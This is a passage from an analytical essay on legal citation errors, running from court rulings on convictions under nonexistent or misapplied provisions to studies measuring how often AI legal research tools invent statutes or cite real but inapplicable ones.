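Relying on outdated law can also mean applying an offence that no longer exists. In *State of New Mexico v. Nicole M. Cruz* (2025), the New Mexico Court of Appeals reversed a conviction for a sexual offence against a minor. The alleged conduct dated from 2020, but the jury instructions described a form of the offence that the legislature had removed from the statute in 2007. The court held such a conviction fundamentally unfair "regardless of whether the evidence would have been sufficient to prove" a crime that does exist. The tax code case also involved outdated law, but the new code had kept the offence. Whether reliance on a repealed provision invalidates a conviction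 therefore depends on what replaced the provision.

Courts disagree about whether a conviction for a nonexistent offence is void. Kansas charged Robert Pollman with shooting at an occupied vehicle, and he pleaded no contest to shooting at an unoccupied one, which the statute did not cover. The error resembles a citation that gives a real statute number with invented wording, because changing one word turned an existing offence into a nonexistent one. In *State v Pollman* (2019), the Kansas Court of Appeals upheld the conviction, holding that a plea to a nonexistent crime can stand if the original charge was valid, the defendant benefited from the bargain, and he entered the plea voluntarily and knowingly. The court thought the parties had more likely misread the statute than invented a crime "out of whole cloth". It accepted that a jury's verdict on the same charge could not stand. Courts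 in New York and Michigan have decided the question both ways.

The Kansas view rests on fairness between two parties to a bargain, which has some appeal because defendants often accept such pleas to avoid a heavier sentence. It does not explain how the parties could acquire the legislature's power to create an offence. Nor does it justify a court in imposing an invented offence on someone who never agreed to it.

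Even in New Mexico, the defendant does not necessarily go free. The state's supreme court decided *State of New Mexico v. Mawu Ekon Revels* (2025) on the same day as Yazzie's case. A jury had convicted Revels of felony murder, a killing in the course of another felony. In New Mexico the other felony must have a purpose apart from endangering the victim, and aggravated assault does not qualify. The court called the conviction a legal nullity but allowed a new trial. It relied on *Montana v. Hall* (1987), in which the US Supreme Court permitted a retrial because the prosecution had "simply relied on the wrong statute".

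A New Mexico Supreme Court ruling counts against a sharp difference in kind between invented and wrong provisions. The court treated a nonexistent crime and a wrong statute as the same sort of defect in the charge, which leaves open whether the defendant is guilty of something else. Prosecutors may correct either defect by starting again under a provision that fits.

### A ban without a penalty

Two South African cases concern provisions that existed but did not make anything punishable. In *R v Forlee* (1917), the accused had bought opium. The legislature had copied the ban on buying it from an earlier act but left out the words that made a breach a crime. The court assumed this was an oversight, reasoned that the ban would be ineffective without a penalty, and held that the purchase was punishable.

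*S v Francis* (1994) had the opposite result. Prosecutors had charged inmates of a rehabilitation centre with absconding in 1993, citing a regulation made under a 1971 act. That regulation made absconding a crime, but a new act had replaced it in 1992. The new act left discipline to the centres and created no crimes, so the court set the convictions aside.

The court in *Francis* drew on the criminal-law scholar C. R. Snyman's distinction between legal norms and criminal norms. A rule that nobody may travel by train without a ticket is a legal norm. It becomes a criminal norm only if the law adds that anyone who breaks it commits an offence. Without that addition, the rule could justify putting a passenger off the train but not convicting him. A provision can therefore exist, be in force and concern the right conduct, and still be the wrong one to cite for a conviction. To notice this, a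 reader has to check what consequence the provision attaches to the conduct.

*Forlee* also shows that the power to enact is the most important part of the argument for a difference in kind. Even a text that can be discussed and interpreted is not law unless someone with that power enacted it. The penal consequence in *Forlee* had an author, a date and published reasons, and lawyers have argued about it ever since. Snyman objected that if the legislature forgets to create an offence, the legislature should correct the mistake. The court in *Francis* saw merit in this objection but did not need to decide the point. If Snyman is right, the judges in *Forlee* had no power to add the penal consequence.

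### When a real provision does the same harm

Stretching a real offence is also wrong because the court lacks the power to do it. Suppose the court convicts Anna under Article 1 on the theory that an hour's use is a small taking. It must then read Article 1 as making temporary use an offence, which is the same rule as the invented Article 4 and one the town never enacted.

This objection succeeds for criminal convictions, as the Turkish publisher's case shows. The two errors can differ more in private law, where a court may apply the rules on sale to a barter, or fill a gap by analogy, so a provision on another subject can still contribute to a lawful decision. The ban on analogy prevents a court from doing this against an accused person.

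The early prosecutions under Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 show how much harm a real provision can do when misapplied. The Act let officers remove or detain people who might be infectious, for screening and assessment. In May 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) reviewed the first 231 cases under the coronavirus laws, as ITV News reported in *Every person prosecuted under Coronavirus Act was 'wrongly charged', CPS admits* (2020). All 44 charges under the Act were wrong because, according to Scottish Legal News, there was no evidence that the cases involved potentially infectious people. The other 187 charges were under separate health protection regulations, and 12 of those were wrong, mostly because someone had applied the Welsh regulations in England or the English ones in Wales.

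The pattern continued in the CPS's *Coronavirus review findings, March-August 2021*, which give totals for prosecutions completed since March 2020. All 295 cases under the Act were wrongly charged, as were 445 of 2,098 under the regulations, or about 21%. Fair Trials' *Single Justice Procedure briefing June 2021* (2021) points out that most coronavirus charges went through a simplified procedure for minor offences, which the review did not cover.

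Martin Hewitt, who chaired the National Police Chiefs' Council, explained that officers had received new powers within days of their announcement. Nobody had invented a law, but courts had already convicted some of the defendants, including a woman whose case The Independent reported. The harm to them was about as great as if the provision had been invented.

The two errors do differ in how people discover them. Checking that a section exists would catch one that Parliament never passed, but it would not have caught the misuse of the Coronavirus Act in any of the 295 cases. To find that misuse, prosecutors had to compare the Act's conditions with the evidence in each file.

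## Why do some systems invent provisions while others pick the wrong one?

Whether a system can invent a provision depends on what it can output. Let $O$ be the set of citations a system can produce, each with its quoted wording, and let $E$ again be all enacted law. The system can cite a fabricated provision only if $O$ contains something outside $E$. It can cite a misretrieved provision whenever $O$ contains an enacted provision that does not govern the case, as it does for any system covering more than one subject.

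Suppose the town's prosecutor asks four systems which article makes Anna's ride punishable. The correct answer is still that none does.

### One question, four designs

A classifier scores every article on a fixed list for how well it fits the facts, and outputs the one with the highest score. Here the list is Articles 1 to 3, and the classifier will probably choose Article 1, because Anna took someone else's movable thing. It can't output Article 4, which is not on the list. If the list is a year old, the classifier might output an article the town has since repealed. Unless its builders added a "no offence" option, it will output an article even if Anna committed no offence.

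Even when models can answer "none", they often pick something anyway. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested ten models on 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each citing an earlier case. The models had to choose which of five holdings (points of law that a court decided) the citation stood for, or answer "none". In 1,670 passages, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was the correct answer. Four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, still picked a holding in 30% to 61% of these passages. Six ordinary language models, which had to reply with the letter of an option, did so in 38% to 86%. The test used inexpensive models and case holdings, so the rates may not carry over to statutes. The six language models could have invented holdings if they had been allowed to write freely, but the test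 limited them to a list of real ones, so any holding they picked in these passages was real but wrong.

A search engine compares the prosecutor's question with every provision in a collection and returns the closest matches. Some engines count shared words, while others convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Either kind will probably rank Article 1 first and show its exact wording. The words "intending to keep it" rule out Anna's case, but they hardly affect the match.

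The errors of STARA, a statutory research tool from Stanford, fit this pattern. STARA goes through a state's code and uses a language model to judge whether each provision is relevant. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked it whether US states had particular rules on unemployment insurance, and compared its answers with tables by government lawyers. Of the 181 "yes" answers that looked wrong at first, 135 were right, and the lawyers had missed a provision. In two of the remaining 46, STARA cited another state's law. In the other 44, it misread real provisions or relied on expired ones that were still printed in the code, such as a Michigan formula for benefit years beginning before October 2000. None of the error types in the paper is an invented provision.

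A search engine can return invented law only if someone has added it to the collection, as happened with one fake case. In June 2023 a New York judge sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and attached one of them to his opinion. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main US legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, added the full text of that fake case, with links to other fake cases. They removed it within a few days.

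No list or collection restricts a language model answering from memory, so $O$ contains any citation the model can write. The model can therefore misapply Article 1, misquote it or invent Article 4, which is plausible because some real codes punish the unauthorised use of vehicles.

With retrieval-augmented generation, the model also receives the text of Articles 1 to 3. This makes the right numbers and wording much more likely, but unless engineers add constrained decoding, $O$ is as large as before and the same three errors remain possible. The search can also leave out the relevant provision.

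### Why the invented numbers look right

Legal texts constantly repeat the same citation forms. A model's training data may contain "Article 812 of the Civil Code provides that" with hundreds of different numbers, so the model learns the pattern well. But the data may include very few texts that explain what a rarely discussed article says. When asked about such an article, the model can still produce a sentence in the right form, with a number in the right range.

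Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain such errors statistically. They start from an easier task than writing, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Mix true statements from the training text with an equal share of random false ones. Any language model can sort this mixture if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a threshold. Let $V$ be the valid statements, $W$ the plausible wrong ones, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}$ the share of the mixture that the model sorts wrongly, and $\mathrm{err}$ the share of wrong statements in what it writes. Then

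$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|W|} - \delta$$

The fraction is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with article numbers. The term $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is by comparing the total probability it gives to the statements above the threshold with their share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that the standard training objective pushes $\delta$ towards zero. So a model that can't tell right article numbers from wrong ones will write wrong ones, even if its training text contains no errors.

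How often this happens depends on how many facts the model has had little chance to learn. Kalai and colleagues base their argument on Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species seen only once, then about a fifth of future sightings will probably be of species not yet in the notebook. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

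For facts that follow no pattern, let $N$ be the number of training examples, $s$ the number of questions answered exactly once in them divided by $N$, and $m$ the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Suppose an imaginary training set has 100 million questions about a code with 1,260 articles, and $s$ is 20%. Each question has 1,259 wrong answers. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the formula gives an error rate of at least 18%. With only a million examples, the third term alone subtracts about 12 percentage points, so the lower bound is much weaker for small training sets.

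The theorem fits statutes only roughly. Nothing about theft determines the number of the article that punishes it, but neighbouring articles usually deal with related subjects, which helps a model guess. Lawyers also mention the important provisions often, and the theory predicts few errors on those. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) similarly argues that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent titles of publications, because most titles appear repeatedly in other texts.

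Models invent references anyway. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), an earlier study by Algaba and colleagues had GPT-4o write 274,000 scholarly references from memory, and only 40% to 50% of them existed. About 90% of the real ones were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field, which supports the link between frequency and accuracy. But rarity can't fully explain the invented references if titles are as common as Kalai and Vempala thought.

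Kalai and colleagues also attribute invented answers to how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right about an article number earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore encourage guessing. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

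They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$ and that a wrong answer should cost $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ then gains by answering only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{which means } p > t$$

With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the 30% guess loses six points on average. A high threshold makes sense for legal citations because, as Demir points out, an unnecessary abstention means an extra lookup for a lawyer, while a wrong citation can end up in a court filing.

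Invented provisions are not inevitable. The two formulas apply to models that have had only their first round of training, and later training can change how they behave. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise output "I don't know". It would be much like the classifier with a "no offence" option, except that it would abstain whenever a question was not in its database.

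Their account also treats all wrong answers alike, whether or not the cited article exists. Whether a wrong guess names a real provision or an invented one probably depends on the numbering. In a long code such as the Chinese Civil Code, almost any wrong number within the range belongs to a real article about something else. A made-up case name with a volume and page number will rarely match a real case, which may be one reason the early scandals were mostly about invented cases. A wrong guess at an article's wording is similarly unlikely to match real text, since there are countless ways to misquote it.

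### Testing the commercial research tools

The first large studies tested models answering from memory. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and colleagues asked general chatbots about US federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports the hallucination rates from that study as 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2, while *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) puts the top of the range at 82%. These models are now several generations old.

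Legal publishers presented retrieval as the solution. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested three retrieval-based tools: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. The Westlaw tool searches cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI searches only practical guides written by the company's lawyers. The researchers also tested GPT-4 without retrieval for comparison.

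They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the test:

- 80 general research questions, some of them from bar exam preparation
- 70 questions about a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law
- 30 questions of plain fact, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 questions with a false premise

One of the false-premise questions asks for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

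People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect, meaning it contained any false information, or misgrounded, meaning it was correct but cited a source that did not support it. For example, an answer would be misgrounded if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, for the right to same-sex marriage. They counted an answer as incomplete if it was a refusal or if it was correct but had no citations. A fourth evaluator independently graded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

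| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | about 17% |
| *Causes, as a share of hallucinated answers* | | | |
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

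An error could have several causes, so the lower rows do not add up to 100%. The Westlaw tool often found useful documents and then misread them, while Lexis+ AI more often searched badly. The Westlaw tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances for error. Ask Practical Law AI matched the low error rate of Lexis+ AI mainly because it left most questions without a full answer. The full answers it did give were wrong almost as often as they were right.

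All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers had told GPT-4, "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary". Among direct answers, those from the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's.

The rates of 17% to 33% count fabricated law, misretrieved law and false statements about cases together, so they don't show how often the tools invent provisions. In the printed examples, the Westlaw tool attributed to Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure a paragraph that the rule does not contain. It apparently based this invented text on a 1996 court decision that its search had found. Asked about deadlines under another bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI described a tax court deadline from a different statute. It also presented a Missouri ban on camping on state land as valid, and cited the judgment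 that had struck the ban down. GPT-4, which had no documents to work from, made up an entire statutory provision.

Magesh and colleagues argue that linking to real documents is not enough to justify LexisNexis's slogan, because by that standard a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would also be free of hallucinations. They think irrelevant citations may be more dangerous than invented ones, because a user has to open and understand the source to notice the problem. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that both companies' tools often cited cases that did not support the stated principle.

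### Newer tests

Magesh and colleagues ran their questions between March and May 2024. As LLRX notes in *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, the study did not cover Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel release of August 2025. UNC Law Library still used the study's 17% to 33% figures in June 2026 to describe how often legal research systems hallucinate, but the figures are better read as results for three products in spring 2024. The questions were also deliberately hard, and the researchers did not present them as a typical sample of what lawyers ask.

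Afane and colleagues tested newer commercial tools alongside STARA, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right and Lexis's Protégé got 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have got 50%. The Westlaw tool answered "yes" far too often and cited real but unrelated provisions. For example, it answered that Alaska may deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, citing sections on food-stamp recovery and child support that do not authorize this. Protégé answered "no" too often and found only 29% of the rules it should have found.

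The comparison probably makes the commercial tools look somewhat worse than they are. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut background information. Some of the researchers had helped develop STARA, and they fully corrected the answer key only for STARA's apparent errors. The incomplete correction seems to matter little for Westlaw, since a sample suggests that few of its apparent false positives were correct (5 of 47).

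Neither of these studies had access to the inner workings of the commercial products. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined research systems whose components were known. It tested eight systems, each pairing one of two search engines with one of four language models released between 2023 and 2025, on 317 questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, and Luxembourg's civil code. Depending on the system and the law, between 8% and 48% of the answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. The paper also gives rates that count only contradicted claims, but several are higher than the broader rates that should include them, so they are hard to interpret.

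Changing the language model made a large difference. With a word-matching search engine, a small Llama model made at least one such claim in 46% of its answers on the civil code, and GPT-5 did so in 8%. With an embedding-based one, Llama's rate fell to 32%, but GPT-5's rose to 22%. A search engine that reduces errors with one model can therefore increase them with another, and testing the search engine alone would not reveal this.

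## How often does each error occur?

Many published error rates combine invented law with real law that does not support the answer, so readers can easily mistake the total for a rate of invention. Ovcharov, for example, cites the 17% to 33% error rate for commercial research tools as the share of responses with fabricated citations, although that range includes other errors.

Only a few studies count nonexistent provisions separately. In tests on Colombian and Taiwanese law, models cited a real but wrong provision much more often than they invented one. In a test on Thai law, the best models of late 2026 almost never invented a provision.

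### Studies that separate the two errors

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* examines 5,140 numbered citations that 15 models gave in answers to 350 questions. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real norm that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a norm that does not exist. The models cited a real but wrong norm about 28 times as often as an invented one.

GPT-5.4 got 90.3% of its citations right, while Nemotron 49B got 23.1%. Only 4.9% of Nemotron's citations were to invented norms, so about 72% must have pointed to real norms that did not support its claims. Nova Lite invented norms most often, in 5.8% of its citations.

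An automated judge sorted the citations. A legal team of three checked the citations in a sample of answers and agreed with the judge in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. In every disagreement, the judge had missed a bad citation, so the true share of bad citations may be somewhat higher than 46.8%. The comparison treated wrong and invented citations as one category, so it does not show how well the judge told them apart.

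Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) used 535 Taiwanese criminal judgments in *TW-LegalBench*, five for each of 107 categories of offence. They gave each model the facts of a case, asked which provisions applied, and compared the answer with the provisions in the judgment. Across the models, 9.9% to 28.3% of the cited provisions did not exist, 70.2% to 89.8% existed but did not apply, and at most 9.9% were right.

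Models that invented fewer provisions were not necessarily more accurate. The open model gpt-oss-120b invented the fewest (9.9%), so it would rank first on an existence check alone, but only 0.3% of its citations were right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented 24.1% and got 5.7% right, the best result among the four commercial models.

These scores are surprisingly low for models that did well on other parts of the same test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, correctly answered 81% of the multiple-choice questions from Taiwanese legal examinations. The low scores are probably due in part to the strict comparison with the judgments, since a provision can be relevant even if the court did not cite it. In the Colombian test, a norm only had to support the model's claim. Chen and colleagues also extracted citations down to the paragraph and item, so a model may have lost credit for citing the right article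 with the wrong paragraph.

The paper does not explain its method for deciding that a provision did not exist. Ovcharov argues that the reported rate of hallucination depends on how complete the register of provisions is. If the Taiwanese register had gaps, some of the provisions counted as nonexistent were real. The study is therefore better evidence that models make both errors than of how often they invent provisions.

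### The newest models

The Taiwanese test included no model released after December 2025. *NitiBench+*, from November 2026, covers 33 models, including some of the latest, and checks every section they cite against a collection of Thai statutes. It leaves out citations that the collection can neither confirm nor refute, which avoids the problem Ovcharov describes.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of the sections they cited. All 13 proprietary models were at or near zero, as were two open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Small models did much worse. Qwen3-8B invented 19.2% of its citations, and OpenThai 2.0 Legal, a model built for Thai law, invented 19.4%.

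The 33 models produced 19,815 invented citations. Of these, 16,209 (82%) named a law that is not in the statute book, and most of those came from two small Nemotron models. The other 3,606 named a real law but gave a section that it does not have. This fits the earlier suggestion that a wrong number within a long code usually belongs to a real article about something else.

The best models have nearly stopped inventing statute sections, though the 0.2% does not measure how often they cite a real section that does not govern the matter. Some researchers doubt that hallucinated citations are becoming less common. *Who Checks the Citations?* finds no consistent fall in hallucination rates, and Demir cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. But GPT-5.1 is about a year older than the best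 models in the Thai test, and both papers mainly cover court decisions, which are harder to cite from memory than statutes.

AI agents, which search and reason in several steps, should in principle make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Zhou and colleagues tested 18 agents on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. They had a language model check separately for invented sources and for real sources that the agent had misapplied or misdescribed, but they publish no separate rate for either. Their results combine 19 kinds of legal error with several kinds of procedural error, such as misreading a search result. Even the best agent made at least one of these errors in 89% of its attempts.

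The way Zhou and colleagues chose their questions raises the 89% figure. They gave the closed-ended questions, which have a fixed correct answer, to six mostly small models, four times each, and kept a question only if all 24 attempts failed. More than half of the final questions are closed-ended. Choosing questions this way is sensible for finding out where agents fail, but the 89% is little evidence of how often an agent would fail on the questions lawyers ordinarily ask.

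### One set of models, two laws

How often a model cites the wrong article also depends heavily on the law. In July 2026, Alrajeh asked three freely available models about the GDPR and the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. She wrote 60 questions about each law and asked every question in both Arabic and English. For each law there were:

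- 24 direct questions about which article governs a matter
- 18 questions asking whether a given article governs a given matter, half of them with the wrong article
- 18 traps, for which no article of that law is the right answer

The models could always reply that no such article existed or that they were unsure, so they never had to guess. Because of limits on free accounts, Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned responses, including 55 from Gemini. She had put the questions in random order, so the missing responses should not favour either law, but Gemini's results are less certain than the others.

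On direct questions about the GDPR, the models named the right article 94% to 100% of the time. On the Saudi law, GPT-OSS did so 7% of the time, Nemotron 13% and Gemini 40%. Between 60% and 77% of the answers to the Saudi questions contained a false citation. Nemotron and Gemini scored slightly higher when asked in English and GPT-OSS slightly higher when asked in Arabic, but these differences were within the margin of error.

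Alrajeh concludes that the models have seen much more text about the GDPR than about the Saudi law. She did not measure this, but it is likely and fits the theory that models make more errors about facts that rarely appear in their training data. A company in Riyadh could not solve the problem by asking its questions in English.

There was a similar gap on the trap questions, where the models correctly answered that no article applied in 89.3% of the GDPR traps and 50% of the Saudi ones. Some of the Saudi traps were about which article of the law sets a deadline that is only in the implementing regulations, and 6 of 9 responses cited an article. Another trap was about the repealed Article 32, which 2 of 4 responses described as if it were in force.

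Both mistakes happen, but these two samples are too small to estimate their rates precisely. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 93% for the deadlines and from about 7% to 93% for the repealed article.

Of the wrong citations on Saudi questions that had an answer, 40% were within three articles of the right one, and the most common mistake was to be off by one. The law has 43 articles, so random guesses would land within three articles at most about one time in seven. Models also wrongly cited a few articles repeatedly, including Article 13, about the duty to inform people (12 times), and Article 7, about making consent a condition (10 times).

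Alrajeh expected that models might transfer article numbers from the GDPR to the Saudi law, but they never did in the 15 responses she checked for this. The false numbers fell within the Saudi law's own range, which suggests that most of them belonged to real articles. Her fabrication rate cannot confirm this because it is a combined figure.

### Right answers with the wrong provision

A model can also answer a legal question correctly but cite the wrong provision. Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, tested this with 238 multiple-choice questions from the Taiwanese bar examination, 118 on civil law and 120 on criminal law. Each question had a verified answer and a provision designated as the correct citation. Liao had four models answer each question five times, with instructions to reason step by step. The instructions did not ask for citations, but the models usually gave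 some.

Liao scored each response on whether the answer was right and on whether it cited the gold provision. The table gives the four possible results for criminal law, as percentages of each model's responses.

| Model | Right answer, gold provision cited | Right answer, gold provision missing | Wrong answer, gold provision cited | Wrong answer, gold provision missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.6 | 42.4 | 15.2 | 20.8 |
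| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 18.5 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.5 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 44.8 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 10.2 |

An ordinary exam score would give full credit to right answers with or without the gold provision. Two thirds of Gemma's right answers lacked it, as did about a third of Qwen's. In civil law, it was missing from 88% to 95% of right answers for every model except Qwen.

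Some of these responses cited nothing, which is a smaller fault than citing the wrong law. If we exclude these, 18.0% to 27.1% of all criminal-law responses had the right answer but cited only provisions other than the gold article. Those provisions were not necessarily wrong, because a question can involve more than one relevant article and Liao's scoring accepts only the gold one. Models can also answer multiple-choice questions correctly by ruling out the other options, so right answers with mismatched citations may be less common when models have to write their own answers.

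Liao did not check whether the other provisions existed, though all were in the correct form. Liao found 548 citations to other provisions in the civil law answers that Gemma got right without citing the gold provision, and 42.2% of these citations were within 50 articles of it. Taiwan's Civil Code has more than 1,200 articles, so these errors also cluster near the gold provision, though much less tightly than those on the short Saudi law.

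Gemma answered one civil-law question correctly all five times but never cited the gold provision, Article 1146. It cited three provisions each time, and seven of the ten pairs of responses had no provision in common. Its answer apparently did not depend on the provisions it cited.

In another experiment, Liao added a sentence to the civil-law instructions allowing models to reason without naming an article if they were unsure of its exact number. The share of responses that cited an article fell from 70.7% to 5.3% for Gemma, from 79.5% to 5.1% for LLaMA and from 89.7% to 4.9% for GPT-4o-mini. Their accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Qwen, which was much better at finding the right provision, still cited articles in 57.3% of its responses, down from 96.4%, and its accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

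So three of the models could reach their answers without writing down article numbers. This does not prove that the citations they dropped were wrong, and Liao makes no claim about the models' internal reasoning. When those three no longer named an article, 85.7% of their responses still appealed to the law in general terms, such as "under the Civil Code".

### False statutes and false precedents

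Models seem to cite statutes more accurately than court decisions. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus write 189 answers to 21 essay questions. A law school graduate then checked every mention of a law or precedent and marked it false if its name or number did not match a real source, or if a quotation contradicted the original.

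By this standard, 381 of 2,575 mentions of laws were false (14.8%), compared with 295 of 441 mentions of precedents (66.9%). The standard is close to the definition of a fabricated provision. It would count an accurate mention of an irrelevant article as correct, so the study gives no rate for misretrieved provisions. The study also relied on a single annotator, and all three models are now old.

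Choi and colleagues compared giving a model the text of the relevant articles, which one of them had selected by hand, with giving it only sample questions and answers. Adding the articles reduced the combined share of false mentions of laws and precedents from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus and from 30.8% to 22.8% for o3, but only from 11.5% to 10.2% for GPT-4o. Since the added text consisted of statutes, it could do little to prevent invented precedents, and the improvement for laws alone may have been larger than the combined figures show.

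The percentage of citations that are false also doesn't show how many errors each answer contains. With no examples or statutes, o3's false-mention rate was about three times GPT-4o's (34.7% against 11.7%). But o3 cited far more law, so it produced about 11 false mentions per answer, while GPT-4o produced about one for every two answers.

The lowest scores come from US case law. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) described legal problems from 1,000 US court opinions to 21 models without search tools and asked them to name the cases each opinion had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. The test is harsh because an opinion may cite a dozen or more cases and the scoring gives no credit for other relevant ones.

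A model can therefore get a low score without inventing any cases. Three reviewers sorted a sample of the unmatched citations into nonexistent cases, garbled citations of real cases, irrelevant real cases, and relevant real cases that the opinion had not used. The paper gives no numbers for these categories.

### Does the model's confidence help?

In Alrajeh's test, the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which citations needed checking. She asked the three models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. The average was 0.95 for correct answers and 0.91 for false citations, and 91% of the false citations had a rating of at least 0.8. A reader who checked only the answers below 0.8 would have caught about 8 of the 90 false citations. A higher threshold would catch more, but the reader would also have to check many correct answers.

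Asking a model directly whether it knows a provision is no more dependable. Liao asked the four models to recite the civil-law provisions in the test and to say so if they were unsure. GPT-4o-mini admitted uncertainty about every one, yet it had cited article numbers in 89.7% of its ordinary answers. LLaMA admitted uncertainty about 92.4% of the provisions and Gemma about only 9.3%. But Gemma did hardly better than LLaMA when Liao gave the models the facts of each civil-law question and let them name up to three provisions. Gemma included the right one 6.8% of the time and LLaMA 5.1%. How readily a model admits doubt seems to depend more on the model than on what it knows.

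The models' answers in *LegalCiteBench* rarely expressed doubt. For every model except GPT-5-mini, more than 94% of answers that scored 40 or less named at least one specific case. For GPT-5-mini, the share was 89%. This is partly because the instructions told the models to act as legal research experts and list the cases directly. When Chen and colleagues told three smaller models not to guess, the share of low-scoring answers that named a case fell from 100% to 62.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 89.8% to 69.9% for Qwen3-14B, but hardly changed for Mistral-7B. None of the three became better at finding the right cases.

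Inconsistent answers might be a better warning sign than stated confidence. In Liao's example, anyone who asked Gemma the same question twice would probably have received two different sets of articles. But this is only one question, and repeating it would not expose a model that cites the same wrong article each time.

### Which error can a reader notice?

| Study | Law tested | Separate rate for nonexistent law? | Nonexistent law | Real but wrong law |
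|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Colombian law | Yes | 1.6% of citations | 45.2% of citations |
| Chen and colleagues | Taiwanese criminal judgments | Yes | 9.9–28.3% of citations | 70.2–89.8% of citations |
| *NitiBench+* | Thai statutes | Yes | 0.2% of citations for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra | Outside this count |
| Alrajeh | Saudi law and GDPR | No, although she defines the category | Combined: 20–26% of responses | Combined: 20–26% of responses |
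| Zhou and colleagues | Chinese law | No, although they define the category | No separate rate | No separate rate |
| Choi and colleagues | Japanese bar exam | No, combined with false quotations | 14.8% of mentions of laws | Not counted |
| Liao | Taiwanese bar exam | No, existence not checked | Not counted | Not counted separately |
| Chen and colleagues | US case law | No, although reviewers sorted a sample | No figures | No figures |

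None of these figures measures how many errors readers catch, so the evidence on that is indirect. Invented provisions are easier to expose than misretrieved ones. Most of the invented Thai citations should be easier still, because a search for the law's title would find nothing.

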